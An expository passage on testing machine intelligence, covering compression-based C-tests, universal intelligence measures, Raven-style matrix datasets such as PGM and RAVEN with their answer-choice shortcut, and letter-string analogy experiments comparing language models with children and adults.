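K(x) = min length(p), over all programs p that output x

The string 1010101010101010 has a low K for its length, because a short program can print "10" eight times. A program that prints a random string of the same length has to contain the whole string.

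Unfortunately no procedure can compute K for every string. The C-test therefore uses a variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds a charge for running time:

Kt(x) = min [length(p) + log₂ time(p)], over all programs p that output x

Here time(p) is the number of steps the program takes. Because of the logarithm, doubling the running time adds as much to the total as one extra bit of program. Suppose a 20-bit program prints a series in 1,024 steps and a 24-bit program prints it in 16. Their totals are 20 + 10 = 30 and 24 + 4 = 28, so the longer program gives the lower value. Kt is computable, and it fits the intuition that a rule is hard to find if it is long or takes a lot of work to check.

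One item in the C-test begins

a, d, g, j

A program for it can start at *a*, print the letter, move three places along the alphabet and repeat. The next letter is *m*, and the series has a difficulty, k, of 9. An item with k = 12 begins

a, a, z, c, y, e, x

The pattern in this series becomes clear when the solver separates alternate letters. Those in odd positions are *a*, *z*, *y*, *x*, which run backward through the alphabet (wrapping from *a* to *z*), and those in even positions are *a*, *c*, *e*, which move forward two places at a time. The eighth letter is in an even position, so it is *g*. A program for this series is longer because it has to track two positions in the alphabet and switch between them.

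Any series can continue in infinitely many ways, so the C-test's designers had to make sure that one continuation was clearly best. Consider *a*, *b*, *d*. If the steps grow by one each time, the next letter is *g*. If each letter's place in the alphabet doubles, from 1 to 2 to 4, the next is *h*. Both rules are short, so a test-taker could reasonably give either answer. The C-test includes a series only if its shortest rule explains every letter and no other rule of similar complexity does. In ordinary IQ tests, the designer judges whether one answer is clearly best.

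The published items run from k = 7 to k = 14. Lower values looked trivial to the designers, and higher ones were hard even for them. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives the scoring rule, which adds up the share of series solved at each difficulty level. The tester can weight all levels equally or give harder ones more weight, for instance by counting a series at level 14 twice as much as one at level 7.

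When the designers gave the test to people, fewer solved the series with higher k. The scores also correlated with the same people's IQ test results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call this correlation strong but give no figure. They also call the experimental procedure amateur and note that many other difficult tasks would correlate with IQ. The link with k is more interesting because a calculation about programs predicted which series people would find hard, without being tuned on a norm sample.

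The Perl program also did slightly better than people on the C-test, and solved some of the series with high k. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare the effect on their research plan to a "fatal torpedo". Although the theory defined difficulty exactly, a program written to solve series could still do well on the test.

This is probably because k measures the length of a rule written out from scratch on a particular computer, and the Perl program did not start from scratch. A solver that already contains the common rules needs only to pick one and fill in a few numbers, so the series is much simpler for that solver than its k suggests. In computation theory, the values of K for a string on any two general-purpose computers differ by no more than a fixed constant, whatever the string. That constant is relatively small for long strings, but for a series of seven letters it could easily exceed the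 value of K itself.

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues introduced a test for leading AI models that, like the C-test, draws on the mathematics of compression and prediction. They present it as free of human-centered questions.

### Tests that respond to the taker

A letter series requires the solver to find a pattern but not to act on it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a broader definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They considered an agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program, that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

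Intelligence of agent π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all environments μ, and V is the agent's expected total reward in each. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit in the environment's shortest description, so simple environments count most.

Nobody could administer this as a test, since it has infinitely many environments, each of which goes on forever, and K is not computable. Sampling a few environments at random would not solve the problem, because almost the whole score would come from tasks too simple to distinguish between test-takers. In a presentation of their work, Hernández Orallo and Dowe calculate that environments with descriptions of eight bits or fewer carry 99.6 percent of the weight.

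A task with a long description isn't necessarily hard either. Hernández-Orallo explains in his 2015 paper that the program that generates a letter series is also the rule the solver must find. An environment, though, can contain elaborate machinery that the solver can ignore because pressing the same button every time earns the full reward. He therefore proposes measuring difficulty by the length of the simplest strategy that does acceptably well. By this definition, any shorter strategy fails at the task.

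Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would work for people, animals and machines, at any speed and any level of ability. They called it "anytime" because the examiner could stop it at any moment and still have a score, which would get more accurate the longer the test ran. The test would begin with very simple environments and adjust their complexity and speed to how well the taker was doing.

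They illustrate the setting with a chimpanzee that can press one of three buttons. A ball appears in one of three cells, and the chimpanzee gets a banana for pressing the matching button. It needs no instructions, because it can learn the task from the bananas. Pressing at random earns a banana a third of the time, but the anytime test requires rewards between −1 and 1 that average zero for random behavior. Giving +1 for a correct press and −½ for a wrong one would meet this requirement. The agent must also be able to influence its rewards at every point.

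*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes a simplified prototype that the team built. It had seven environments, each with three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around the cells in the same kind of pattern. Test-takers earned a reward by landing on Good's cell and lost one by landing on Evil's, so they did better if they learned the pattern and followed Good. The test took 350 moves, or a little over 20 minutes at about four seconds a move. People saw abstract symbols on a screen, and the designers avoided symbols that would give away which character was which, such as a skull and crossbones. Programs received the same information as data.

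*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) tested people and Q-learning in identical environments. Q-learning is a simple, well-known algorithm that learns by trial and error, keeping a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. In an earlier trial of Q-learning on its own, the algorithm had earned less in environments that the theory rated as harder, and its results had differed sensibly from those of a program that moved at random, as the team had hoped. But people did not clearly outperform the algorithm in the 2011 comparison.

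The team offered several explanations. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to record much of what could happen in them. Good and Evil did not react to the taker, and there was no noise to distort its table of rewards. People are good at applying what they learn in one environment to the next, but the test did not let them do so. The prototype also lacked the adaptive part of the design. These explanations are reasonable, but the team gave them after seeing the result, so the explanations needed support from further experiments.

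Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, concluded that the prototype could be given to very different takers, as a universal test should be, but "does not measure intelligence properly". They could be definite because everyone already knew that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and a valid test had to reflect that. The same check is much harder to apply to two advanced AI models when nobody knows in advance which should score higher.

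### From hand-written programs to general models

The Perl program is an extreme case of a common practice. In their review of about thirty programs, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that developers tended to write part or most of the solution into the code, and that very few programs handled more than one kind of test. They warn about the "big switch", a small program that identifies the type of problem and passes it to a specialized solver. A developer could cover a large battery of tests this way and still have a system that was useless for anything else.

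This objection, in its original form, does not apply to a general model, such as a language model trained on a broad range of text. Nobody writes rules for number series into it, and it can read a question without someone retyping it in a special format. It arguably meets the wording of Detterman's second level, since its developers choose the learning algorithm before supplying the data, and the model organizes the information during training. But the data may contain published tests, their solutions and advice on how to pass them. Exposure to test items, or very similar ones, during training is called contamination, and it can give a model much of what Sanghi gave the Perl program by hand. People can also practice for tests, but Besold and colleagues note that practice helps them only to a limited extent, and there is no reason to expect the same limit in machines.

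The CAPTCHA objection applies fully to general models because it concerns how designers choose test items, not how developers built the models. When designers replace a test each time models solve it, as later happened with the ARC puzzles, the same question arises about what the replacements measure.

General models have not provided the missing reference population either. Researchers can now give one test to dozens of models and calculate averages and correlations, which would have been pointless with a few specialized programs, but the results depend on which models they include. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo noted in 2012 that the population of machines, whatever it might be, was changing quickly, and norms based on one year's models would soon be out of date. Researchers also can't safely apply human g loadings to a language model, any more than to a Perl script, until someone has checked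 for measurement invariance between models and people.

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines*, by Hernández-Orallo, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, says that ordinary IQ tests evaluate narrow abilities on the assumption that these reflect human abilities across a broad set of tasks. Reading the Perl program's code was enough to show that this assumption was false for that program. The assumption is more plausible for a general model, which can do many things and may well have some abilities that rise and fall together. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, because a high score on one kind of puzzle doesn't settle it.

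Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommended that AI researchers stop relying on fixed collections of items and write generators that produce new ones. They also wanted batteries with many kinds of problem, varied in difficulty and presentation, to make the big switch impractical. A generator makes memorizing answers useless. It protects less against a system that has learned the generator's rules, because a program with a stock of common rules could solve the C-test's series even though they were produced by computation.

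## Machine-generated Raven matrices and trained neural networks

In 2018 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a generator for Raven-style matrices and used it to make more than a million puzzles. Chi Zhang and colleagues published a second large set, RAVEN, in 2019. For several years, researchers tested almost every new neural network for matrix puzzles on one or both of these sets.

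These older networks were specialized programs trained on a single kind of puzzle, so their scores don't show what current AI models can do. The case is still useful because the researchers knew exactly what their networks had seen in training, which is rarely true of a general model, and because RAVEN had a flaw that anyone can check by hand.

### How the generators build a puzzle

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, called their set Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). They started from the rules that Carpenter and colleagues had found in Raven's test, and defined each puzzle by one to four triples. A triple combines three choices:

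- **Relation:** progression, AND, OR, XOR, or consistent union (Carpenter and colleagues' distribution of three values).
- **Object:** shapes or lines.
- **Attribute:** size, shade of gray, number, position or type.

Some combinations make no sense, such as a progression in the type of line, and 29 triples remain.

Suppose the generator picks a progression in the number of shapes and an XOR on the type of line. XOR ("exclusive or") means that the third cell in a row contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two. The generator then chooses values that fit both rules. For example, a row might start with one shape over a vertical line, followed by two shapes over a vertical and a diagonal line. The third cell must then have three shapes over a diagonal line. Next, the generator sets the attributes that no rule governs, such as the size of the shapes. It either keeps them constant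 or varies them at random as a distraction, while avoiding accidental rules. Finally, it draws the images.

RAVEN has similar rules but more varied layouts. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Yang and Kunda, 2023) describes seven layouts, including a single object in the center of each cell, a three-by-three grid of objects, and one object inside another. The rules always run along the rows and apply to the objects' number or position, type, size and color. Both sets offer eight answer choices, so random guessing gets 12.5 percent right on average.

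### A million practice items

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with numerical weights on the connections between them. During training, a program repeatedly gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. PGM has 1.2 million puzzles for training and 200,000 for the final test. A person doing one puzzle a minute for eight hours a day would need almost seven years to finish the training set.

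By contrast, people who take Raven's test see at most 60 items. Yang and Kunda stress that the examiner tells them which answer to a practice item is right but never why. The test is supposed to measure their ability to work out the reason themselves.

The networks needed so much practice because they started with no knowledge of images and had to learn even to recognize a square from the puzzles themselves. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, point out that tests written for people have too few items for this. If a network failed after training on so few, nobody could tell whether its design was poor or it needed more data. But training on the puzzles also taught the networks the rules, the layout and the patterns in the generator's output. The term for familiarity with tests in Cattell's formula therefore became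 very large for the networks, and it could not cancel out in a comparison with people who had never had such practice.

Barrett and colleagues compared several kinds of network. A simple image-recognition network got 33.0 percent of the puzzles right, and a much deeper one, ResNet-50, got 42.0 percent. The Wild Relation Network, which they designed for the task, did best, with 62.6 percent, or 78.3 percent when the puzzles had no distracting attributes. It scores each of the eight answer choices by comparing every pair of images among that choice and the eight given cells, then combining the results. It picks the choice with the highest score.

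The networks that achieved these scores received the cells and choices as 16 separate pictures, so they didn't have to find them on a page. Stabinger and colleagues argue that this greatly overstates how well such networks would do in realistic conditions. They also doubt an earlier success, in which Hoshen and Werman trained a simple network to continue sequences of changing pictures with 97 percent accuracy. A similar network scored only 33 percent on PGM, so the earlier one may have memorized its puzzles or exploited an unintended pattern in them.

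### When test items differ from training items

The figure of 62.6 percent is for test puzzles that were new but came from the same generator with the same settings. Barrett and colleagues also trained their best network on restricted sets of puzzles and tested it on puzzles that differed in a specific way:

| What was new in the test puzzles | Accuracy on puzzles like those in training | Accuracy on the new kind |
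|---|---|---|
| Only the particular puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes and shades between the trained ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Familiar triples in new pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Triples never used in training | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Rules about the shade of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes and shades beyond the trained range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

The sets differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is within each row of the table. In the last row, the network had trained on the lower half of the range of sizes and shades and was tested on the upper half. If sizes run from 1 to 10, the network might have trained on a matrix row with sizes 1, 3 and 4 and then been tested on one with sizes 6, 8 and 9. The rule is the same, but accuracy fell from 69.3 percent to 17.2 percent, not far above guessing.

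A rule is abstract to the extent that it does not depend on particular examples. Someone who understands "gets bigger" can apply it to any sizes they can tell apart. The network had learned something that hardly worked outside the sizes and shades in its training set, so its success on ordinary test puzzles was weak evidence that it had learned an abstract rule.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest that the network may not have perceived the unfamiliar values properly, in which case the failure was at least partly one of vision. This explanation is less convincing for rules about the shade of shapes, where accuracy was exactly at chance. The network had been trained on rules about the shade of lines and about other attributes of shapes. Its training puzzles presumably also included shapes in many shades, because attributes without a rule often varied at random. But the shade of a shape had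 never affected the answer, so training would have encouraged the network to ignore it. Barrett and colleagues think that a person who could apply XOR to the color of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the color of shapes. They add that people have limits too, and might be unsure what XOR means for sizes.

However, the network did more than memorize puzzles. It did well on values between those it was trained on, and scored far above chance when familiar triples appeared in new pairs. Barrett and colleagues also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle, which helped it recombine what it had learned but not extend it to new values. Accuracy rose to 76.9 percent on ordinary test puzzles and from 41.9 to 56.3 percent on new pairs, but fell slightly, to 15.5 percent, on values beyond the trained range.

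### Finding the answer without the puzzle

RAVEN's flaw was in its answer choices. The generator made each of the seven wrong choices by changing one attribute of the right answer. This was meant to make the puzzles hard, since anyone who overlooked a rule would be left with more than one plausible choice. But it also made the right answer the one that all the others resembled.

The matrix item worked through earlier, whose answer was three black squares, has the same flaw. Here are its four listed choices without the grid:

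| Choice | Number | Shade | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | three | black | squares |
| B | three | black | triangles |
| C | two | black | squares |
| D | three | gray | squares |
| **Most common value** | **three** | **black** | **squares** |

Three of the four choices have three figures, three have black figures, and three have squares. Combining the most common number, color and shape gives three black squares, which is choice A. This majority vote finds the right answer without any information about the matrix's rows, columns or rules. The same method works with RAVEN's eight choices.

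A network can learn this shortcut without being programmed to, because training strengthens whatever leads to right answers, and the vote is much simpler than working out four rules. In 2021, Sheng Hu and colleagues and, separately, Yaniv Benny and colleagues showed this by training networks on the answer choices alone, with the grid removed. According to Yang and Kunda, these "context-blind" networks reached accuracies from over 70 percent to over 90 percent, and some did better than networks that had the whole puzzle. A high score on RAVEN was therefore no evidence of reasoning unless researchers could rule out the shortcut.

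Barrett and colleagues had already run this check on PGM in 2018. Their context-blind network scored 22.4 percent, so PGM's answer choices also contained some clues to the correct answer, but not nearly enough to explain the best network's 62.6 percent.

Designers of human tests had used more varied wrong answers. Yang and Kunda describe a 2010 generator by Matzen and colleagues that imitated Raven's own items. Its wrong choices included copies of cells in the grid, altered versions of the right answer, and altered versions of another wrong choice. With this mixture, the right answer is not necessarily the choice that most resembles the others.

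### The repaired sets

Hu and colleagues created Impartial-RAVEN, or I-RAVEN, by keeping RAVEN's grids and replacing the answer choices. For each puzzle, they picked three attributes and one wrong value for each, and used every combination of right and wrong values. In the example, the number could be three or two, the shade black or gray, and the shape square or triangle, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 choices. Each value appears in exactly four of them, so the vote is tied on every attribute. Each choice also has exactly three others that differ from it in a single attribute, so no choice stands out as the center of the group.

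Benny and colleagues built their version, RAVEN-FAIR, by starting with the right answer, changing one attribute to get a second choice, and then repeatedly altering a randomly picked existing choice to get another. Context-blind accuracy fell below 20 percent on both repaired sets. Yang and Kunda still see a weakness in RAVEN-FAIR. Because the right answer is there from the start, it has more direct variants on average than the wrong answers do, and a solver that learned this could beat chance over many puzzles.

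A more thorough remedy is to have the network produce the answer. In *Towards Generative Abstract Reasoning*, Shi, Li and Xue (2024) trained a network called RAISE without showing it any wrong choices. It breaks each image into attributes, selects a rule for each attribute from a set it has learned, and uses these rules to generate the missing image. To score it on the usual test, the researchers counted the choice closest to its prediction as its answer.

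RAISE got 90.0 percent on RAVEN and 92.1 percent on I-RAVEN. Shi and colleagues attribute the small improvement to I-RAVEN's wrong choices being less similar to the right answer. A network that relied on the majority vote would have done much worse on I-RAVEN. Generating the answer protected RAISE from that shortcut, but the puzzles were still familiar to it. It had trained on RAVEN's grids, with labels naming the rules for 5 percent of the puzzles in the simplest layouts and for all the puzzles in two of the grid layouts.

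The same problem occurs in tests other than matrices. Stabinger and colleagues describe a test in which a network has to classify two patches of black and white squares as having the same pattern or different ones. Patches that differ often contain different numbers of black squares, so the network can often get the answer by adding up the pixels. Neither this test nor RAVEN contains words or facts, which prevents a network from relying on knowledge of the world, but it can still learn regularities in how the designers made the items. People could exploit the same regularities, but they would have to notice them in a few dozen items, usually without being told which of their answers were right.

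### What practice does to validity

Even with the answer choices repaired, it is still unclear what a trained network's score measures. Yang and Kunda argue that training on these sets prepares a network for a very narrow range of puzzles, whereas people with little or no practice can handle many other kinds of visual reasoning problem. The same score therefore supports a broader conclusion about a person than about a network. Yang and Kunda consider it invalid to interpret the networks' results as human intelligence test results.

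Practice may matter a lot for people on these puzzles too. When Barrett and colleagues informally tried PGM puzzles on people, some with extensive experience of such tests scored above 80 percent, while newcomers often did very badly. Yang and Kunda think this makes PGM look more like a test of crystallized than of fluid intelligence. An informal trial is weak evidence, but it is another reason not to treat PGM as a larger version of Raven's test. Barrett and colleagues published no human baseline because they thought comparing untrained people with trained networks would be misleading.

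Yang and Kunda argue that the counterpart to an item on a human test should be a whole learning task rather than a single puzzle. Each task would have one set of puzzles for training and another for testing, and the two sets would differ more in some tasks than in others. The rows of the table of PGM results could then serve as items of varying difficulty, and a network would score higher the further it could generalize from its training puzzles. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence. The method requires the tester to know what the network was trained on, as Barrett and colleagues did because they had generated all the training data themselves.

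## Matrix and letter puzzles written as text for language models

Unlike the networks built for PGM and RAVEN, a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and it can attempt kinds of puzzles it wasn't trained to solve. Researchers call this zero-shot performance. It is closer to how people take Raven's test, with little or no practice.

Early language models could not process images, so researchers rewrote nonverbal puzzles as strings of digits, letters or labels. This reversed Raven's nonverbal design, because the model receives the puzzles entirely as text, the only medium it was trained on. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) still describes such puzzles as based on "well-established nonverbal human IQ tests".

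Rewriting an item as text also removes part of the task. Someone looking at a cell with three black squares has to notice that number, shade and shape matter, whereas the text "3, black, square" already lists those features. Camposampiero and colleagues call this "oracle perception" because it assumes the solver has flawless sight. Carpenter and colleagues' programs had the same advantage.

### Digits in place of figures

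In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu published *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3 on four kinds of problem: word analogies, analogies between stories, matrices of digits, and letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) describe the materials and repeat three of the four experiments in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

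The digit matrices use rules from Raven's test. In these examples, slashes separate the cells of a row:

| Rule | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 / 2 / 2 | 5 / 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 / ? | 6 |
| Distribution of three | 2 / 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 / 2 | 6 / 2 / ? | 5 |
| Progression | 2 / 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 / ? | 6 |
| Logic (OR) | 1 / 3 / 1 3 | 5 / 6 / 5 6 | 1 5 / 6 3 / ? | 1 3 5 6 |

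Harder items combine up to three rules, though the logic rules always appear alone. GPT-3 did better than the human participants on these matrices. GPT-3 was no longer available when Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both got 81 percent right, close to GPT-3's earlier results. People got 72 percent right.

Letter strings come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who proposed them as a small, simple setting for studying analogy. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people answer *i j k m*. Webb and his coauthors used six kinds of change:

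- adding the next letter to a sequence
- replacing the last letter with the one after it
- replacing the first letter with the one before it
- removing a repeated letter
- correcting a letter that is out of place
- sorting the letters

They made some items harder by changing the second string in other ways, which they called generalizations. For example, if *a b b c* becomes *a b c*, then 1 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4 should become 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4. The solver has to apply the rule for letters to numbers and treat each pair of digits as a unit.

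Webb and his coauthors compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) on the letter strings. The students' accuracy varied widely, but GPT-3 beat their average on most types of problem. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning that the ability appeared without training for that purpose.

How impressive this was depends partly on the comparison group. The people Lewis and Mitchell recruited online did better than the UCLA students on the simplest letter strings and on the digit matrices. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli, 2025), another replication, tested Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. The model beat people on the digit matrices but not on the letter strings.

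The digit matrices may also be easier than the test they imitate. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, cite an objection by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who disputes that the two are about equally complex and difficult. The students in Carpenter's study had to work out which part of one figure corresponded to which part of another, but digit matrices don't require this step because each digit is already a separate symbol with a fixed identity.

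### Changing the alphabet

Webb and his coauthors created the digit matrices from scratch, so GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They were less sure about the letter strings, and acknowledged during peer review that a number of web pages discuss such problems. Hodel and West argued that a claim of zero-shot reasoning requires problems the model has never seen, even in close variants.

One way to check is to change a convention the task normally relies on while keeping the reasoning the same. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. They altered 11 tasks this way and found that the language models of the time could do the new versions to some extent, but consistently did worse than on the usual ones.

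For letter strings, the convention is the order of the alphabet. Hodel and West shuffled it and printed the new order above each problem. Here is the same item in both forms:

| | Ordinary alphabet | Shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| **First 13 letters** | a b c d e f g h i j k l m | x y l k w b f z t n j r q |
| **Last 13 letters** | n o p q r s t u v w x y z | a h v g m u o p d i c s e |
| **Example** | a b c d → a b c e | b f z t → b f z n |
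| **Problem** | i j k l → ? | p d i c → ? |
| **Answer** | i j k m | p d i s |

In the ordinary version, the last letter moves forward by one, from *d* to *e*, so *l* becomes *m*. In the altered version, *n* comes after *t* in the printed list, so the rule is the same. Since *s* comes after *c* in that list, the answer is *p d i s*.

Hodel and West made their items slightly harder by using steps of two letters. They gave 50 problems of each type to GPT-3 and tested 121 students at the University of Washington. With the shuffled alphabet, GPT-3 got fewer than 10 percent right on four of the six types, while the students did about as well as on the original problems. GPT-3 did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which require only letters already in the string.

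Lewis and Mitchell moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, and also made up alphabets from non-letter symbols. On problems with no generalizations, people got 75 percent right across all the alphabets, compared with 49 percent for GPT-3, 35 percent for GPT-3.5 and 45 percent for GPT-4. People's accuracy stayed fairly level as the alphabet became stranger, but the models' accuracy dropped, most of all with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder problems. With three generalizations, people got only 26 percent right and GPT-4 got 20 percent, whatever the alphabet, which left little room for either to get worse.

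The models had not simply misunderstood the instructions. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 for the next letter in an altered alphabet, it was right every time, and it was almost as good at naming the previous letter.

They also altered the digit matrices. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to people or models, though this test left out progressions because the symbols have no order. Moving the empty cell from the bottom right corner to a random position did not hurt people, who got 77 percent right, but GPT-4 fell from 81 to 48 percent, even though it could point out the empty cell when asked. This is probably because, when the gap comes last, the answer is also the next piece of text, which is what a language model learns to predict.

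### The argument about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet added a second task. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new order, which means counting along a list, and that language models were known to count badly. They compared this to testing young children or animals, where an experimenter has to make sure that failure on a side task is not mistaken for a lack of the ability being tested.

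A test of this explanation used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In one problem, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and GPT-4 had to work out what *k w b f* changes to. It wrote code to look up the letters' positions in the puzzle's reordered alphabet, found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to 17 (counting from 0), and moved *f* forward two places to get *k w b t*. Nobody had told it to use code or that positions mattered.

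In the published version by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), GPT-4 alone solved 21.7 percent of the shuffled-alphabet problems, while GPT-4 with code execution did about as well as people. When the researchers told the latter not to run code, it solved 22.5 percent, so running code made the difference. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning without code helped, but not enough to match people. GPT-4 also correctly stated how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet only 10.8 percent of the time.

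Contamination probably doesn't explain the success with code. The version of GPT-4 that the team used had training data from after Hodel and West published their problems, but it did just as well on a second alphabet they made up.

The 2024 version of the reply lists the errors of GPT-4 with code, from which its accuracy on each type can be worked out:

| Type of change | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
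| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 |
| Sort | 6 |
| Correct a letter out of place | 0 |

In nine of the failures at extending a sequence, the problem had a step of two, but GPT-4 used a step of one and did not run code to check. This fits the counting explanation. Many of the failures at sorting and correcting have a different cause. In one problem, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*, and the solver has to do the same to *h r q a j*. Sorting by the shuffled alphabet gives *j r q a h*, the official answer. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives *h a q r j*. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed another rule that fit the example, and Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar proportion among people's errors. A score on these items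 therefore partly measures whether the solver agrees with the designers about which rule is the natural one, much as Greenfield argued about tests in other cultures.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the claim that the altered items require counting. They argued that a solver can see what comes after *c* without knowing that *p* is the 21st letter. The solver only has to understand what "next" means and apply it to an unfamiliar order, which is the ability they had changed the alphabet to test. They added that Hofstadter had meant arithmetic to play no part in letter strings, and that using code to turn letters into numbers replaces the unfamiliar problem with a familiar number series. Webb and his coauthors answered that people also solve problems by restating them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 had come up with the restatement on its own.

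The counting explanation is stronger for steps of two than for steps of one. GPT-4 could name the next letter perfectly when that was the whole question, yet it often failed on the simplest analogies, which required the same skill. But code helped so much that GPT-4 probably had some grasp of the analogies. It seems to have been able to do the parts separately but not to combine them reliably in an immediate answer.

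The two sides also disagreed about what they were testing. GPT-4 solved many more problems when its harness let it run code. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what information the model receives and retains and which tools it can use. Whether the additional solutions count as the model's own reasoning depends on whether the test is meant to measure the ability to find one's place in a new alphabet or treats that as a side task, and no experiment can settle that question.

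### An alphabet of symbols for children

If the altered items required a demanding extra skill, young children should have struggled with them. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, along with 62 adults and four language models from 2024. Everyone solved five short problems in the Latin alphabet, the same five in the Greek alphabet, and the same five again with an ordered list of symbols:

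\* @ % ! ^ # ~ $ { ? = :

The first problem in the Latin alphabet was *a b* → *a c*, *g h* → ?, and the answer was *g i*. The symbol version was \* @ → \* %, ~ $ → ?, and the answer was ~ {. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code.

| Percent correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
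| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o did nearly as well as adults on puzzles in the Latin alphabet but worse than the children on puzzles with symbols. Three of the four models scored higher than the children on the Latin puzzles, but all four scored lower on the symbol puzzles.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested the skills separately. All the models could repeat a symbol, which requires no knowledge of the order, but they had trouble moving backward or two places forward in the list of symbols. This supports part of the counting explanation. However, Claude 3.5's accuracy on the analogies fell by 22 percentage points even though it could name neighboring symbols about equally well in all three alphabets.

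Letter-string puzzles require knowledge of alphabetical order, even though they look like a test of pure reasoning. This does not bias a comparison between two adults who both know the order, just as having to count to three does not bias a comparison on a matrix item. Language models have also learned the ordinary order from text, so ordinary letter strings appear to put models and people on an equal footing. The difference shows up on items that alter the order, because adults and schoolchildren can learn a new order from a printed list and use it straight away, while these models often could not.

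Notation can affect people's performance too. Participants in Lewis and Mitchell's study did much worse with symbols once a problem included a generalization. But a change that barely affects an item's difficulty for people can make the item far harder for a model, so human results alone are not enough to show that two versions of a test are equivalent.

### Models that reason before answering

GPT-3, GPT-4 and the four models in the children's study are now old, and most of these experiments required an immediate answer. Stevenson and colleagues limited each reply to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, which left no room to write out any reasoning. Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. None of the letter-string studies described here tested a reasoning model on a shuffled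 alphabet, so the evidence about whether the gap has closed comes from related tasks.

*I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) presents the test most similar to the digit matrices. It turns I-RAVEN's puzzles into numbers, lengthens the rows from 3 cells to 10, and raises the number of possible values from 10 to 1,000. With the longer rows and larger range of values, GPT-4's accuracy on attributes that followed an arithmetic rule fell from 74 to 8 percent. The reasoning models declined less, with o3-mini falling only from 74 to 61 percent and DeepSeek R1 from 75 to 66 percent. GPT-4 also needed 21 prompts per puzzle to get these results, compared with one for the other two models.

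The reasoning models did much worse when the researchers imitated imperfect eyesight by adding ten irrelevant attributes with random values and replacing each exact value with a probability distribution. Either change alone lowered accuracy moderately, but together they cut o3-mini's accuracy on whole puzzles from 81 to 17 percent and R1's from 83 to 23 percent, not far above chance. Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how much of this drop reflects a weakness peculiar to models. People might also do badly on a long table of numbers in which most entries are irrelevant and the rest are uncertain.

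Familiar wording could still mislead models in 2025. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports that eleven leading models often reproduced the reasoning for well-known logic puzzles when given slightly altered versions. A model can also reach a correct answer with the wrong rule. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best models often used superficial shortcuts to explain their solutions to simplified ARC-style grids, given as text or images.

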